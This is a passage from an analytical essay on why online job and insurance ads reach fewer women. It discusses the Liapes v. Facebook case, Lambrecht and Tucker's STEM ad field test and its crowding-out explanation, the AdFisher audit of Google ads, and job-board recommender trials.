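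Only a modest claim about waste carries over from insurance to ads. An advertiser has a legitimate interest in not paying to reach people who won't respond, and accurate predictions help it avoid that. This is a good reason to let a shop aim its ads, but it has less moral force than the insurer's argument that, without accurate predictions, one customer would have to pay for another.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

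Crash rates and life expectancies would be much the same if insurers didn't use them to set prices. Charging young men more doesn't cause their crashes, and charging women higher pension contributions doesn't make them live longer. Response rates to ads are different, because people's interest in a product or a career depends partly on what they have seen before.

In Arrow's model of hiring, which Cowgill and Tucker cite, employers' low expectations of a group come true. In 1993 the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed that this can happen even when two groups have the same abilities.

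A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, works as follows. Workers decide whether to train for a job that would earn them an extra $9,000. Training costs range from nothing to $10,000, spread evenly across workers. Employers can't see who has trained, so they give a test. Trained workers get a good result a third of the time and an unclear one otherwise. Untrained workers get an unclear result a third of the time and a bad one otherwise. Employers hire everyone with a good result and nobody with a bad one. They hire a group's workers with unclear results only if at least half of those workers are trained.

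| | Group that employers trust | Group that employers doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' response to an unclear result | Hire | Reject |
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 33% |
| Chance of the job without training | 33% | 0% |
| Expected gain from training | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Share of the group that trains | 60% | 30% |
| Trained workers among the unclear results | 75% | 46% |

The last row matches what employers believed at the start. They are right to accept unclear results from the trusted group and reject them from the other, and an auditor who checked their records would find no error. But the employers' own rule produced the real difference in training between the groups. If employers had begun with the opposite beliefs, that difference would have been reversed.

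Job ads could create the same kind of loop as ads for investment funds, but the effect is probably much weaker than in hiring. Being turned down for jobs is a strong reason not to train, while not seeing an ad is a small influence alongside schools, parents and friends. The models show that an accurate click rate doesn't prove a gap is fair, but they don't show that advertising caused the gap.

Coate and Loury also found that hiring quotas can discourage training, because employers may meet a quota by setting the standard for the group they doubt so low that its members have little reason to train. Evening out ad delivery carries less of this risk, because a woman who sees the job ad still has to qualify for the job.

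### Life insurance ads that some women never saw

In 2020, Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Facebook user without life insurance, sued the company in California. She said that she wanted a policy and that Facebook never showed her several ads for policies she would have qualified for. Ladder had limited its ad to people aged 25 to 45, Health IQ to men aged 30 to 64, and National Family Assurance to men aged 30 to 49. Liapes also alleged that Facebook's delivery algorithm relied heavily on age and gender even when advertisers had excluded nobody.

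Actuarial fairness can't explain why two of these ads went only to men. Women live longer on average, so they are usually cheaper to insure against death, which is why the Belgian insurers charged van Vugt and Basselier, both men, more. The advertisers may have expected men to buy more or larger policies, but that is a prediction about sales, not risk.

In *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the California Court of Appeal reversed a trial court's dismissal of the case. The trial court had reasoned that Facebook's tools were neutral and merely affected some groups more than others. The Court of Appeal was deciding only whether the claims could proceed, so it had to assume that Liapes's allegations were true. It concluded that building tools that expressly sorted people by age and gender, as she alleged Facebook had done, could amount to intentional discrimination under the Unruh Civil Rights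 Act, California's law on equal access to businesses.

The California Court of Appeal did not accept Facebook's commercial reasons as a defense. A business may give a discount to anyone who brings a coupon, because any customer could do that, but it may not give one only to women. The court repeated an earlier ruling that the "quest for profit maximization can never serve as an excuse for prohibited discrimination". It also rejected Facebook's defense under Section 230, a federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what other people post. Facebook had allegedly made advertisers choose an age range and gender, and had then used those characteristics itself to decide who saw the ads. If so, it had helped create the alleged discrimination.

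Critics thought the ruling went much too far. Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, objected that the judges had ignored how insurers routinely price life insurance by age and gender. But that practice weakens the case for withholding the ad, because an insurer that can adjust its price when Liapes asks for a quote takes on no extra risk by telling her the policy exists.

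NetChoice (2023), a trade group for internet companies, argued in a letter to the California Supreme Court that targeted ads help markets "clear" by matching buyers with the goods they want. That is often true, but Liapes said that she was a willing buyer and that the targeting kept the sellers' ads from her.

A more serious objection came from the think tank ICLE (2023), which called the plaintiff's argument "a boundless theory of liability". Facebook's training material had advised bridal shops to consider targeting women and beard-grooming businesses to consider targeting men. The appeal court's reasoning about profit would seem to apply to those businesses too, and to the maternity shop. One limit on liability is that plaintiffs must have suffered the discrimination themselves. Liapes could point to a product that she wanted and qualified for, but few men could do the same with maternity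 jeans.

On January 10, 2024, the California Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Outten & Golden's *Supreme Court of California Denies Facebook's Request to Review Liapes v. Facebook* (2024). The firm represents Liapes, and in June 2026 its page on the case listed no later ruling or settlement. The appeal court's decision lets Liapes pursue her claims, but she would still have to prove that Facebook's system worked as she described.

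## The view that competing bids, not bias, keep job ads from women

Unlike the life insurers in the Liapes case, who chose to leave women out, the imaginary engineering firm tried to reach a woman and lost the auction because a rival bid more for her attention. Economists call this *crowding out*. If it explains why job ads reach more men, the gap can arise without anyone involved having a view about which jobs suit women.

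Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) provide the main evidence in *Algorithmic Bias?*. They ran one ad about science careers in 191 countries and investigated why men saw more of it. Their explanation depends on how advertisers with different aims affect one another in an auction.

### How rivals crowd women out

*Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019) gives an example with two advertisers. Each has $30 and bids $1 per impression, but the first bids only for women and the second bids for everybody. Men and women visit the site in turn, and ties are broken at random. After 20 men and 20 women have visited, the second advertiser has won all 20 men and half of the women. It has spent its $30 on an audience that is two-thirds male, although it bid the same for everyone and the platform made no predictions about who would respond.

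An advertiser that bids the same for men and women can reach no women at all if its rivals bid slightly more for them. Nasr and Tschantz (2019), in *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions*, imagine an advertiser that values an impression at 20 for either sex, while its rivals bid 21 for women and 5 for men. It wins all the men's impressions and none of the women's. The rivals might be selling makeup, and few people object when companies advertise makeup mainly to women. Google suggested this explanation for the gap that Datta and colleagues found in ads for career coaching.

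Two advertisers can each behave fairly and still produce an unfair result together, as Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved. Suppose an employer bids for a random 60% of qualified people of each sex. A seller of household goods bids for 50% of the women and 20% of the men, and wins whenever both bid. The job ad then reaches:

qualified women: 60% × (1 − 50%) = 30%

qualified men: 60% × (1 − 20%) = 48%

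The employer could bid more for women, but that might only hide the problem. Dwork and Ilvento point out that sellers of household goods may value new mothers the most. An employer that raises its bids for all women may reach enough additional women without young children to equalize the totals for men and women, while new mothers still never see the ad.

### One ad in 191 countries

Lambrecht and Tucker ran their test in 2016 with a small website about careers in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The ad had a picture representing these fields and the words "Information about STEM careers". They placed it on Facebook, with a separate campaign for each country, and targeted it at men and women over 18.

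The website bid up to $0.20 a click. At the end of each day it paused any campaign that had reached more than 5,000 people. If a campaign had not reached that many after a week, the website raised its bid, to at most $0.60. It raised bids in 29 countries, mostly richer ones such as the United States and Switzerland, where ads cost more.

| Age | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Extra impressions to men | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
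|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Men received about 2.53 million impressions, 28% more than the 1.98 million women received. The gap in the number of people reached was larger, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more often. In an average country and age group, the ad reached 228 fewer women than men, or roughly 500 women for every 730 men. In Lambrecht and Tucker's later summary, women aged 25 to 34 were 40% less likely to see the ad than men of the same age.

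Women clicked at a higher rate in every age group. Lambrecht and Tucker report average click rates of 0.131% for men and 0.167% for women. Dividing total clicks by total impressions gives slightly higher rates, 0.141% and 0.177%, probably because the published averages count each person's clicks only once.

### Clicks, time on the site and national inequality

The women who saw the ad clicked more than the men did, so Lambrecht and Tucker rejected the explanation that Facebook's software had learned that women ignore ads like this one. They also asked 152 Americans how likely they would be to click, on a scale from 1 to 5. Women averaged 2.11 and men 2.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

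They also considered whether Facebook aimed for the same number of clicks from every group, and so showed the ad less often to groups that clicked more. They dismissed this because the number of clicks varied widely between age groups. However, the totals for men and women were almost the same, at 3,570 and 3,507 clicks. They had no evidence that Facebook balances clicks in this way, and an ordinary auction can also produce nearly equal totals.

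In the United States, Lambrecht and Tucker found evidence against another possible explanation, that women saw fewer ads because they spent less time on the site. Women made up 54% of Facebook users there, and they liked and commented on more posts than men. Advertisers could reach 33 million American women and 26 million American men through an interest in science or engineering.

The worldwide figures are less clear. According to Facebook's data, women made up 59% of active users, but men held 56% of profiles. Men also received 56% of the ad's impressions. If profiles are the better guide to who could have seen the ad, most of the overall gap in impressions disappears. Activity is probably the better guide, since people see ads only when they load pages. But Lambrecht and Tucker did not know how many men and women in each country could have seen the ad, so they could not compare the shares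 of men and women who saw it.

The software might instead have picked up local prejudice. If so, the gap in reach should be wider where women have fewer opportunities. Lambrecht and Tucker compared countries using World Bank figures on women's employment, girls' primary and secondary schooling, and laws and institutions that support equality. Neither these measures nor national income was significantly related to the gap.

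This was a weak test. The equality index covered only 42 countries, and the analysis grouped every country without a score with the low scorers. When Lambrecht and Tucker counted impressions instead of people, two of the measures were correlated with the gap after all, but in opposite directions. The gap was narrower in countries where more girls attended secondary school, as we would expect if prejudice explained it, and wider where more women worked. Comparing countries also can't detect a stereotype that the software applies everywhere. If it had learned from users worldwide that science ads suit men, it could have favored men in Sweden as much as in Pakistan.

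### The price of reaching women

At the time, Facebook told advertisers how much to bid for a good chance of reaching a particular group. Lambrecht and Tucker collected these suggestions by country, age and sex. The average was $0.45 a click, and the suggested bid for women was about 5 cents higher than for men.

Across age groups, the difference in bids only partly matches the gap in impressions. Suggested bids were higher for women than for men by about 1 cent at ages 18 to 24, 12 cents at 25 to 34, and 10 cents at 35 to 44, and the gap in impressions was smaller in the youngest group than in the next two. But at ages 45 to 54 the difference in bids fell to 3 cents, while men still received 37% more impressions. Some of these estimates are also imprecise, and the one for ages 25 to 34, the group that matters most to the argument, is only weakly significant.

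Advertisers have a reason to pay more to show ads to women. Lambrecht and Tucker cite an estimate that women control $4.3 trillion of the $5.9 trillion that American consumers spend. They also obtained data from an online retailer whose products included picture frames, coat racks and skateboard decks. The retailer had run identical Facebook campaigns aimed separately at men and women. Women who clicked on the ads were more likely than men who clicked to add something to their carts, and the difference was largest among younger people.

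Suppose a retailer makes $10 on each sale, and 4% of women's clicks lead to a sale but only 3% of men's. A click is then worth 40 cents from a woman and 30 cents from a man, so the retailer can afford to bid a third more for women. Lambrecht and Tucker's data came from only one retailer and recorded what people put in their carts, not what they bought. The data help explain why a company might bid more for women, but they can't be used to estimate how many companies do.

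Later evidence supports the claim that women cost more to reach. Mehrjoo, Cuevas and Cuevas (2024), in *Online advertisement in a pink-colored market*, collected Facebook's price estimates for more than 4.5 million possible audiences in 187 countries and 40 territories. Women cost more per impression than men in 79% of the audiences, and 22% more on average. The audiences were not a representative sample, because the researchers had picked interests strongly associated with one sex.

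The same data raise a problem for the price explanation. The typical extra cost of reaching women was 31% in the most developed countries and 5% in the least developed. If prices caused the gap in the STEM ad, the gap should have been wider in rich countries, but Lambrecht and Tucker found no significant difference. This doesn't refute their explanation, because the two sets of data are about six years apart and the comparison by national income was imprecise.

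The extra cost has also appeared on Google. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with an American state agency that was advertising help for people starting businesses. When they ran separate campaigns for men and women in early 2025, impressions to women cost more. In an earlier campaign, which the agency had set up to get as many clicks as possible, men had received 55% of the impressions that went to people whose sex Google had identified. But men had also clicked on those ads more often, so prices were not the only plausible cause.

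A modest difference in price may be enough to skew who sees an ad. *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* (2023) describes simulated job campaigns in which a woman's click cost 10% more on average than a man's. Advertisers that bid the same for both sexes reached a disproportionate number of men, especially when their budgets were small.

### Why a woman's click cost no more

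Lambrecht and Tucker's own campaign seems to contradict the price explanation. If women were more expensive to reach, their clicks would presumably have cost more, but the website paid an average of $0.12087 for a woman's click and $0.12086 for a man's.

Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that the auctions the website lost may be the explanation. The website bid the same maximum for everyone, so when the price of reaching a woman exceeded that maximum, it lost the auction and paid nothing. The average price includes only the auctions it won.

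An example with invented rival bids shows how this works. The website bids $0.20 a click. Men click on 0.15% of impressions, so a thousand impressions to men produce 1.5 clicks and are worth $0.30. Women click on 0.18%, so a thousand impressions to women are worth $0.36. The highest rival bid per thousand impressions is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $0.60 for each man and from zero to $0.90 for each woman. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

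| | Men | Women | Women, if rivals valued them like men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website's bid per thousand impressions | $0.30 | $0.36 | $0.36 |
| Range of the top rival bid | $0 to $0.60 | $0 to $0.90 | $0 to $0.60 |
| Share of auctions the website wins | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Average price per thousand impressions | $0.15 | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Clicks per thousand impressions | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Average price per click | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |

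The website wins the auctions for 50% of men and 40% of women, but pays an average of 10 cents a click for both. When it wins, the rival's bid lies somewhere between zero and the website's own bid of 20 cents, so on average it pays half its bid. Rivals' bids in the auctions it loses don't affect that average, however high they are.

The example comes close to the real results in two other ways. Men receive 25% more impressions than women, compared with 28% more in the field test. If equal numbers of men and women load a page, they produce almost equal numbers of clicks, because women see fewer ads but their higher click rate nearly makes up the difference.

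The last column shows what would happen if rivals valued both sexes equally. The website would win more women than men, because women click more, and it would still pay 10 cents a click. Equal click prices are therefore compatible with crowding out but are not evidence for it. Mehrjoo and colleagues also found nearly equal click prices in the later Facebook data, with a median difference of 1.2% between men and women, even though impressions to women cost much more.

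In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker said that spending more would reach more women but would not change their share of the audience. In the worked auction, this holds only until the website wins every man. If it doubles its bid to $0.40, it wins every man and 80% of women, so men still receive 25% more impressions. Higher bids can then add only women, and at $0.50 the website wins every woman too. Ali and colleagues later found that larger daily budgets did reach a higher share of women.

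### Google, Instagram and Twitter

Lambrecht and Tucker repeated the test on three other platforms, this time only in the United States. They spent $181 on Google's network of websites and set budgets of about $100 each for Instagram and Twitter. Men received more impressions on all three.

| Platform | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Men's click rate | Women's click rate | Cost per thousand impressions to men | Cost per thousand impressions to women |
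|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 38,000 | 26,817 | 0.97% | 1.71% | $1.84 | $3.42 |
| Instagram | 9,595 | 1,560 | 0.59% | 0.27% | $5.61 | $4.70 |
| Twitter | 66,243 | 52,363 | Not available | Not available | $0.71 | $0.59 |

The Google result is similar to the Facebook one. Women saw fewer ads but clicked much more often, and their clicks cost about the same as men's, 20 cents compared with 19.

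On Instagram, only about one impression in seven went to a woman, and men clicked more than twice as often. Lambrecht and Tucker acknowledge that the difference in click rates may have made the gap worse. They also take the cost of a click, $1.74 for a woman and $0.95 for a man, as a sign that women were more expensive to reach. But the click figures for women are based on about four clicks, and one more would have changed them considerably. An impression also cost slightly less for a woman than for a man.

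Women's impressions were also cheaper on Twitter, by about 16%. This gives no support to the idea that rivals bid more for women, though it doesn't prove that they bid less, since the price again covers only the auctions that the ad won. Together, the three tests make it less likely that the original gap was specific to Facebook, but they don't show that it had the same cause everywhere. On Instagram, a difference in predicted clicks is at least as plausible a cause as a difference in price.

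### A gap that nobody intended

If Lambrecht and Tucker are right, no one involved meant to keep women from seeing the ad. The website asked for the ad to be shown to both men and women. Retailers bid more for women because women bought more, and a retailer that does so can pass Becker's outcome test. Facebook gave each slot to the ad with the highest score. A regulator who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that the website or Facebook intended to discriminate.

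Publishing the software would not have prevented this mistake. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that a regulator who read the code would have found a reasonable-looking program for keeping advertisers' costs down. The gap came from thousands of other companies' bids, which are not in the code. To predict it, the regulator would have needed to know who was bidding to reach women and how much.

This is a good argument against relying on published code alone, and it would hold even if bids were not the cause. A stereotype learned from users' behavior would also be hard to find in the code, because it would be spread across the numbers in a trained model. But a regulator with access to the platform could still investigate the gap by checking the model's predictions for men and women separately and looking at the bids.

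Competition is also unlikely to remove the gap. Becker argued that market forces would limit discrimination in hiring, because workers whom prejudiced employers turn away are cheaper to hire, so an unprejudiced firm can profit by employing them. Lambrecht and Tucker observe that advertising reverses this, because women, the group policymakers worry about, cost more to reach. An employer that insists on reaching women and men equally therefore has higher costs than one that doesn't.

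Facebook's response was broadly in line with this view. Its vice president of ads told Scientific American that campaigns may reach more men or more women for many reasons, including "the demand from other advertisers to reach the same audience". The vice president also mentioned how people respond to an ad, the explanation Lambrecht and Tucker had rejected for their campaign.

Even if competing bids explain why women see fewer job ads, the bids themselves may be unfair. Dwork and Ilvento accept that sellers of maternity clothes should be able to bid more for women, but consider it debatable for sellers of household goods. Women are valuable to these sellers partly because they do most of the household shopping. If they do it because people expect them to, that expectation raises the price of advertising to women and leads to fewer job ads for them, even though the sellers weren't thinking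 about jobs.

### What the field test could not settle

Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence about rival bids "suggestive rather than conclusive". They could not see the other bids or how Facebook's algorithm worked, and they say they cannot tell how far such algorithms are themselves biased. They also avoid the word "experiment", because they did not assign anything at random.

Lambrecht and Tucker's most important omission was a second ad. With only one, they could not separate the effect of the market from the effect of the ad's subject. They could have run an ad for something unrelated to science at the same time, with the same settings. If higher bids for women were the only cause, that ad should have shown a similar gap. If Facebook had instead linked science with men, it should have reached a more balanced audience.

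Tucker went further in the interview and said the problem would apply to any product or service, because women's attention costs more everywhere. That claim is too broad, because the cosmetics and supermarket cashier ads that Ali and colleagues ran went mostly to women. The higher price of reaching women therefore can't fully explain who sees an ad.

The higher click rate among women is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes only the women who saw the ad, and crowding out affects which women see it. Suppose the website bids $0.20 a click, and half of the men but only a quarter of the women are keen on science. Keen people click on 0.24% of impressions, so a thousand impressions to them are worth $0.48 to the website. Everyone else clicks on 0.08%, so a thousand impressions to them are worth $0.16.

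Now suppose rivals bid $0.10 per thousand impressions for men and $0.30 for women. The website outbids these rivals for all the men but only for the keen women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are keen | 50% | 25% |
| Click rate if everyone saw the ad | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Share who see the ad | 100% | 25% |
| Click rate among those who see it | 0.16% | 0.24% |

In this example, women in general are less interested in the ad than men, yet the advertiser's report would show them clicking 50% more often. This is because rivals bid more for women, so the ad reaches only the women most interested in it. Something similar may have happened in the field test if Facebook could predict which women were likely to click. A lower predicted click rate for most women could then have added to the gap, even though the women who saw the ad clicked more than the men.

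This probably doesn't account for all of the difference in clicks. At ages 18 to 24, the suggested bid for women was only about a cent higher than for men, so the bar for showing them the ad should have been nearly the same. Women of that age still clicked about a sixth more often than men. The small survey also found no sign that women were less interested, although people's guesses about what they would click on are weak evidence of what they actually click on.

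The field test is therefore good evidence that a job-related ad can reach far fewer women without anyone asking for it. It makes crowding out a plausible cause, and later price data support the claim that women usually cost more to reach. But the test does not show how much of the gap came from rival bids and how much from Facebook's predictions.

### The separate campaigns that Facebook refused

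If prices are the problem, an advertiser could run separate campaigns for men and women and spend more on the one for women. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this with the same STEM ad. Facebook automatically rejected it because its rules did not let employment ads exclude either sex. In its explanation, the company referred advertisers to federal law against discrimination in hiring.

Lambrecht and Tucker found it ironic that a rule meant to prevent discrimination blocked the simplest way to correct an imbalance nobody intended. Retailers can target ads at women, which raises the price of reaching them, but employers are not allowed to target job ads at women to make up for it.

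The rule is meant to stop employers from running a campaign only for men, or giving a campaign for women a token budget. If Facebook allowed separate campaigns, it would have to check that employers ran both and that the two reached similar numbers of people. Equal budgets would not guarantee similar reach, as Nasr and Tschantz point out, because the same money buys fewer impressions for the group that costs more to reach. At the prices in the worked auction, $150 buys a million impressions to men but about 833,000 to women.

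Lambrecht and Tucker proposed that platforms offer to distribute an ad equally across groups, so that employers would not have to target by sex. Meta has since introduced a system that adjusts the delivery of job, housing and credit ads so that the people who see them match the people eligible to see them, according to Corpus and Koenecke. Their own project could use separate campaigns because the state agency was promoting help for new businesses, which Google's restrictions did not cover.

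## The view that unequal job ads are wrong whatever the cause

In 2014, Datta and colleagues found that Google showed ads about highly paid executive jobs far more often to browsers set to male than to browsers set to female. They couldn't tell why, but they argued that the result would be unjust whatever the reason. Their argument applies even if men see more job ads because advertisers bid more to reach women, in which case it may be that nobody treated women unfairly.

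### How AdFisher compares two groups of browsers

The researchers wrote a program called AdFisher, which opens many copies of the Firefox browser and uses each one to imitate a different person. They call these simulated users *agents*. Every agent starts with no browsing history, so Google knows almost nothing about it. For the experiment on gender and jobs, AdFisher took 1,000 agents through the same steps:

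1. It made half of them male and half female, at random, by changing the gender on Google's Ad Settings page.
2. It sent them to 100 popular employment websites, as if they were looking for work.
3. It opened the *Times of India* news site, reloaded the page several times and saved the text ads that Google supplied, up to five per page.

The agents never clicked on an ad, and apart from the gender setting they all did the same things, so differences in how men and women browse can't explain a difference in the ads the agents received.

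The researchers used the ads shown to 900 agents to train a classifier, a program that predicts an agent's gender from the ads it received. They did this without specifying what difference to look for. The classifier gives each ad a positive or negative weight, multiplies the weight by the number of times the ad appeared, and adds up the results. It predicts one gender if the total is above zero and the other if it is below. The researchers then tested the classifier on the remaining 100 agents. If the gender setting had no effect on ads, it should have been right about half the time.

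Keeping 100 agents aside guards against mistaking a chance pattern for a real one. A search through 43,000 ads will turn up some pattern by chance, but that pattern is unlikely to appear again in new data. The method also means that the researchers did not go looking for executive job ads. "This just came out of the blue," Anupam Datta said in *Questioning the Fairness of Targeting Ads Online* (Spice, 2015), a Carnegie Mellon University news release.

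A classifier can still do well on 100 agents by luck, so AdFisher runs a *permutation test*. It keeps the classifier's guesses fixed, repeatedly shuffles the labels "male" and "female" among the agents, and counts how many guesses are right after each shuffle. If the gender setting doesn't affect the ads, the real labels should match the guesses no better than the shuffled ones. The *p-value* is the share of shuffles that match at least as many guesses as the real labels do. Unlike many standard tests, the permutation test doesn't assume that one agent's ads have no effect on another's. That assumption would be false here because all the agents draw on the same advertisers' budgets.

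Timing was also a problem, because the researchers could run only ten agents at once and the ads on offer change from hour to hour. If an advertiser's daily budget ran out at noon, morning agents would see its ads and afternoon agents would not, whatever their gender. AdFisher therefore ran the agents in *blocks* of ten, with five of each gender running at the same time, and shuffled labels only within a block, so it never compared a morning agent with an afternoon one. A single block would have been too small to reveal a subtle effect, since ten agents can be divided into two groups of five in only 252 ways. With ten blocks in the test data, the number of possible arrangements has 25 digits, so AdFisher tried a random million of them.

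### The ads for "$200k+" jobs

The classifier correctly predicted the gender of 93% of the test agents. The researchers ran five experiments on gender, so they corrected the p-value for the added chance of a fluke. The corrected value was still below 0.00005, so the gender setting almost certainly changed the ads.

The two ads that best identified male agents were headed "$200k+ Jobs - Execs Only" and "Find Next $200k+ Job", and both came from the same career coaching company. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. Each group received a little under 22,000 ads, so these two made up 8.6% of the male group's ads and 1.5% of the female group's.

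The ads that best identified female agents were for a general job listing service and a car dealer's parts department. But not every difference fitted a stereotype. For example, an ad headed "Become a Youth Counselor" appeared 310 times to male agents and never to female ones.

The other four experiments on gender found no clear difference.

| Date in 2014 | Sites visited first | Where AdFisher collected ads | Correct guesses | P-value before correction |
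|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Job sites | *Times of India* | 93% | 0.000005 |
| May | None | *Times of India* | 48% | 0.77 |
| July | Job sites | *Times of India* | 55% | 0.20 |
| July | Job sites | *The Guardian* | 57% | 0.12 |
| July | Job sites and ten popular US sites | *Times of India* | 56% | 0.14 |

The third row is from a rerun of the original experiment. Between May and July, the number of coaching ads fell from 2,170 to 48, and one of the two versions disappeared. All 48 went to male agents, so the pattern had not reversed. But only 15 agents received one, and a random 100 agents would include just one or two of them, so the rerun was unlikely to detect the gap even if it persisted. The rerun shows how much the May result depended on one company's advertising.

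### What simulated browsers can't show

AdFisher records which ads arrive but not how they were chosen, so it can't distinguish targeting from delivery. The coaching company may have asked to reach men, Google's system may have predicted that men would click more, or other advertisers may have outbid the company to reach women.

*Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2018), a later legal study of the finding, reports that the company denied targeting by gender and said it wanted people over 45 with high pay and executive experience. The agents had no age, salary or career, so these preferences could explain the gap only if Google's system treated the gender setting as a sign of those traits.

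The experiment also can't show how common such gaps are, and the researchers don't claim that it does. They found one gap, involving one company on one news site in one month. Corpus and Koenecke reviewed later audits of ads for jobs, education and housing, and concluded that skewed delivery has persisted and tends to reinforce stereotypes.

It is harder still to say what real women saw. A real executive has years of browsing history, which may affect the ads Google shows her far more than a box ticked on a settings page. If she reads about business every day, she may get more coaching ads than a male agent did. Men and women also differ on average in what they read and click, and the experiment deliberately removed those differences. The gap among real users could therefore have been larger or smaller than the nearly six-to-one ratio among agents. Lambrecht and Tucker, in contrast, measured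 how their science careers ad was shown to real people but couldn't isolate the effect of gender.

### Why the researchers called it unjust

Datta and colleagues use "discrimination" in two senses. In the causal sense, it means that group membership changes the ads a person receives, which their experiment demonstrated. In the moral sense, it means unjust treatment, which they hold no experiment can demonstrate, because evidence about what happens can't prove what ought to happen.

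They present their moral judgment of the coaching ads as a personal belief. They argue that the pay gap between men and women could grow if men get more encouragement to seek coaching for highly paid jobs.

They then argue that the cause makes no difference to this judgment. They would still consider a decision made purely for money to be discrimination. They would be just as concerned if an algorithm had learned on its own that men were more likely to click, because "the amoral status of an algorithm does not negate its effects on society."

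This directly answers the defense that an ad platform merely predicts what people want. An accurate prediction shows that the advertiser got good value. The researchers object to what happens to the women who never see the ad, which the prediction's accuracy does not show. But their objection depends on those women losing something, and the experiment did not measure whether they did.

### Information as a gate to jobs

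The argument does not have to rest on the pay gap, because people cannot apply for a job they don't know exists. *Digital advertising*, by the American advocacy organization PolicyLink, starts from the more general point that the jobs people can apply for, the homes they can rent or buy, and the terms on which they can borrow all depend on access to information.

Suppose an engineering firm's audience contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, all equally qualified and interested. The ad reaches 300 men and 200 women, and 5% of those who see it apply. The firm then draws five names at random from the applicants.

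| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| In the audience | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| See the ad | 300 | 200 |
| Apply | 15 | 10 |
| Hired, on average | 3 | 2 |

Every applicant has the same chance of being hired, so an auditor who compared the applicants with the people hired would find nothing wrong. But before the ad ran, each man had a 0.3% chance of getting a job and each woman had a 0.2% chance. Fair hiring can't make up for unfair advertising, because the firm never considers the women who didn't hear about the job.

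The numbers in the table would be the same whether the firm disliked women, the platform misjudged their interest, or a shoe shop outbid the firm. Intent affects how much we blame someone, but it doesn't change a woman's chances. An employment office at the top of a flight of stairs keeps out a man in a wheelchair whether the architect meant to exclude him or never thought about it.

This argument and the one about pay can lead to different conclusions. Ali and colleagues' ads for supermarket cashiers went mostly to women. Those jobs pay modestly, so someone concerned only about the pay gap might not mind that fewer men saw the ads, and might even object that the ads steered women toward low-paid work. Someone concerned about access would say that unemployed men didn't get a fair chance to apply. In the July rerun, Google showed an ad headed "Business Loans for Women" 70 times to female agents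 and once to a male agent. That could help narrow an income gap, but men who needed a loan would have missed the ad.

The argument from access is more consistent because it applies to anyone who might want the job. It is also more demanding, since it rules out gaps that most people would consider harmless or even helpful. A defender could allow exceptions for ads meant to make up for an existing disadvantage. But they would then have to consider each gap's cause and effects, and could no longer say that all such gaps are wrong.

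### The trouble with coaching ads

The ads behind the AdFisher result came from a company that sold coaching to people who hoped to get better jobs, and it had no jobs of its own to offer. But people often retell the result as a finding that Google showed men ads for better jobs, and one of the researchers, Amit Datta, described it in much the same way in Spice.

The ads could have widened the pay gap only if men bought the coaching and it got them better-paid jobs than they would have found anyway. The researchers had no evidence of either. If the service was poor value, the real women whom the female agents simulated were better off missing it.

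The objection weakens this example more than the principle. Coaching, training courses and career advice can lead to jobs, and someone who never hears of them has fewer ways to get ahead. But someone who misses an ad for an actual vacancy loses an opportunity much more directly. Ali and colleagues' job ads are a better test of the principle, although the researchers placed them to study ad delivery, not to hire anyone.

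### Whether missing an ad costs anyone a job

A woman who misses an ad may still find the job on a job board or hear about it from a friend, and a woman who sees the ad may ignore it. Showing an ad to fewer women doesn't necessarily mean that fewer will apply, and fewer applications from women don't necessarily mean that fewer will be hired.

The nearest tests come from job boards, which can choose at random who sees which openings. *How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) reports preliminary results from a trial with 1.9 million users of Sweden's largest job board. Some users saw a personal list of recommended vacancies, and others saw the ordinary site. Those with a list clicked on the recommended vacancies 44% more often, but they clicked on other vacancies less, so their total clicks rose by only 0.4%. Their employment rate was about 0.7% higher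 over the next six months.

Recommending a vacancy had a larger effect on where people worked, raising a person's chance of working at that workplace by 10%. Much of this came from people taking one suitable job instead of another, and the net gain across all the jobs that suited them was 2%. The extra applications were less likely to succeed than the ones people would have sent anyway.

A French trial found a similar pattern. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) studied about 800,000 job seekers and emailed 500,000 of them links to firms that were likely to hire. The emails made people 18% more likely to get a job at a recommended firm but only 1% more likely to find work at all, and the gain was in short-term contracts. About one in 143 applications prompted by the emails led to a job.

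In both trials, what people saw affected which job they got much more than whether they got one. The effect on which job they got matters more for the argument about women, because the complaint about engineering ads is that women end up in other jobs, often worse paid.

The effect of a single ad is probably very small, however. In Lambrecht and Tucker's field test, women received about 548,000 fewer impressions than men. At the women's click rate of 0.177%, the missing impressions would have brought roughly 970 more women to the website. If the ad had been for a vacancy, one in ten of those women had applied, and their applications had succeeded as often as the French ones, fewer than one more woman would have been hired across 191 countries. A gap of this size matters only if it recurs in thousands of campaigns and usually runs in the same direction.

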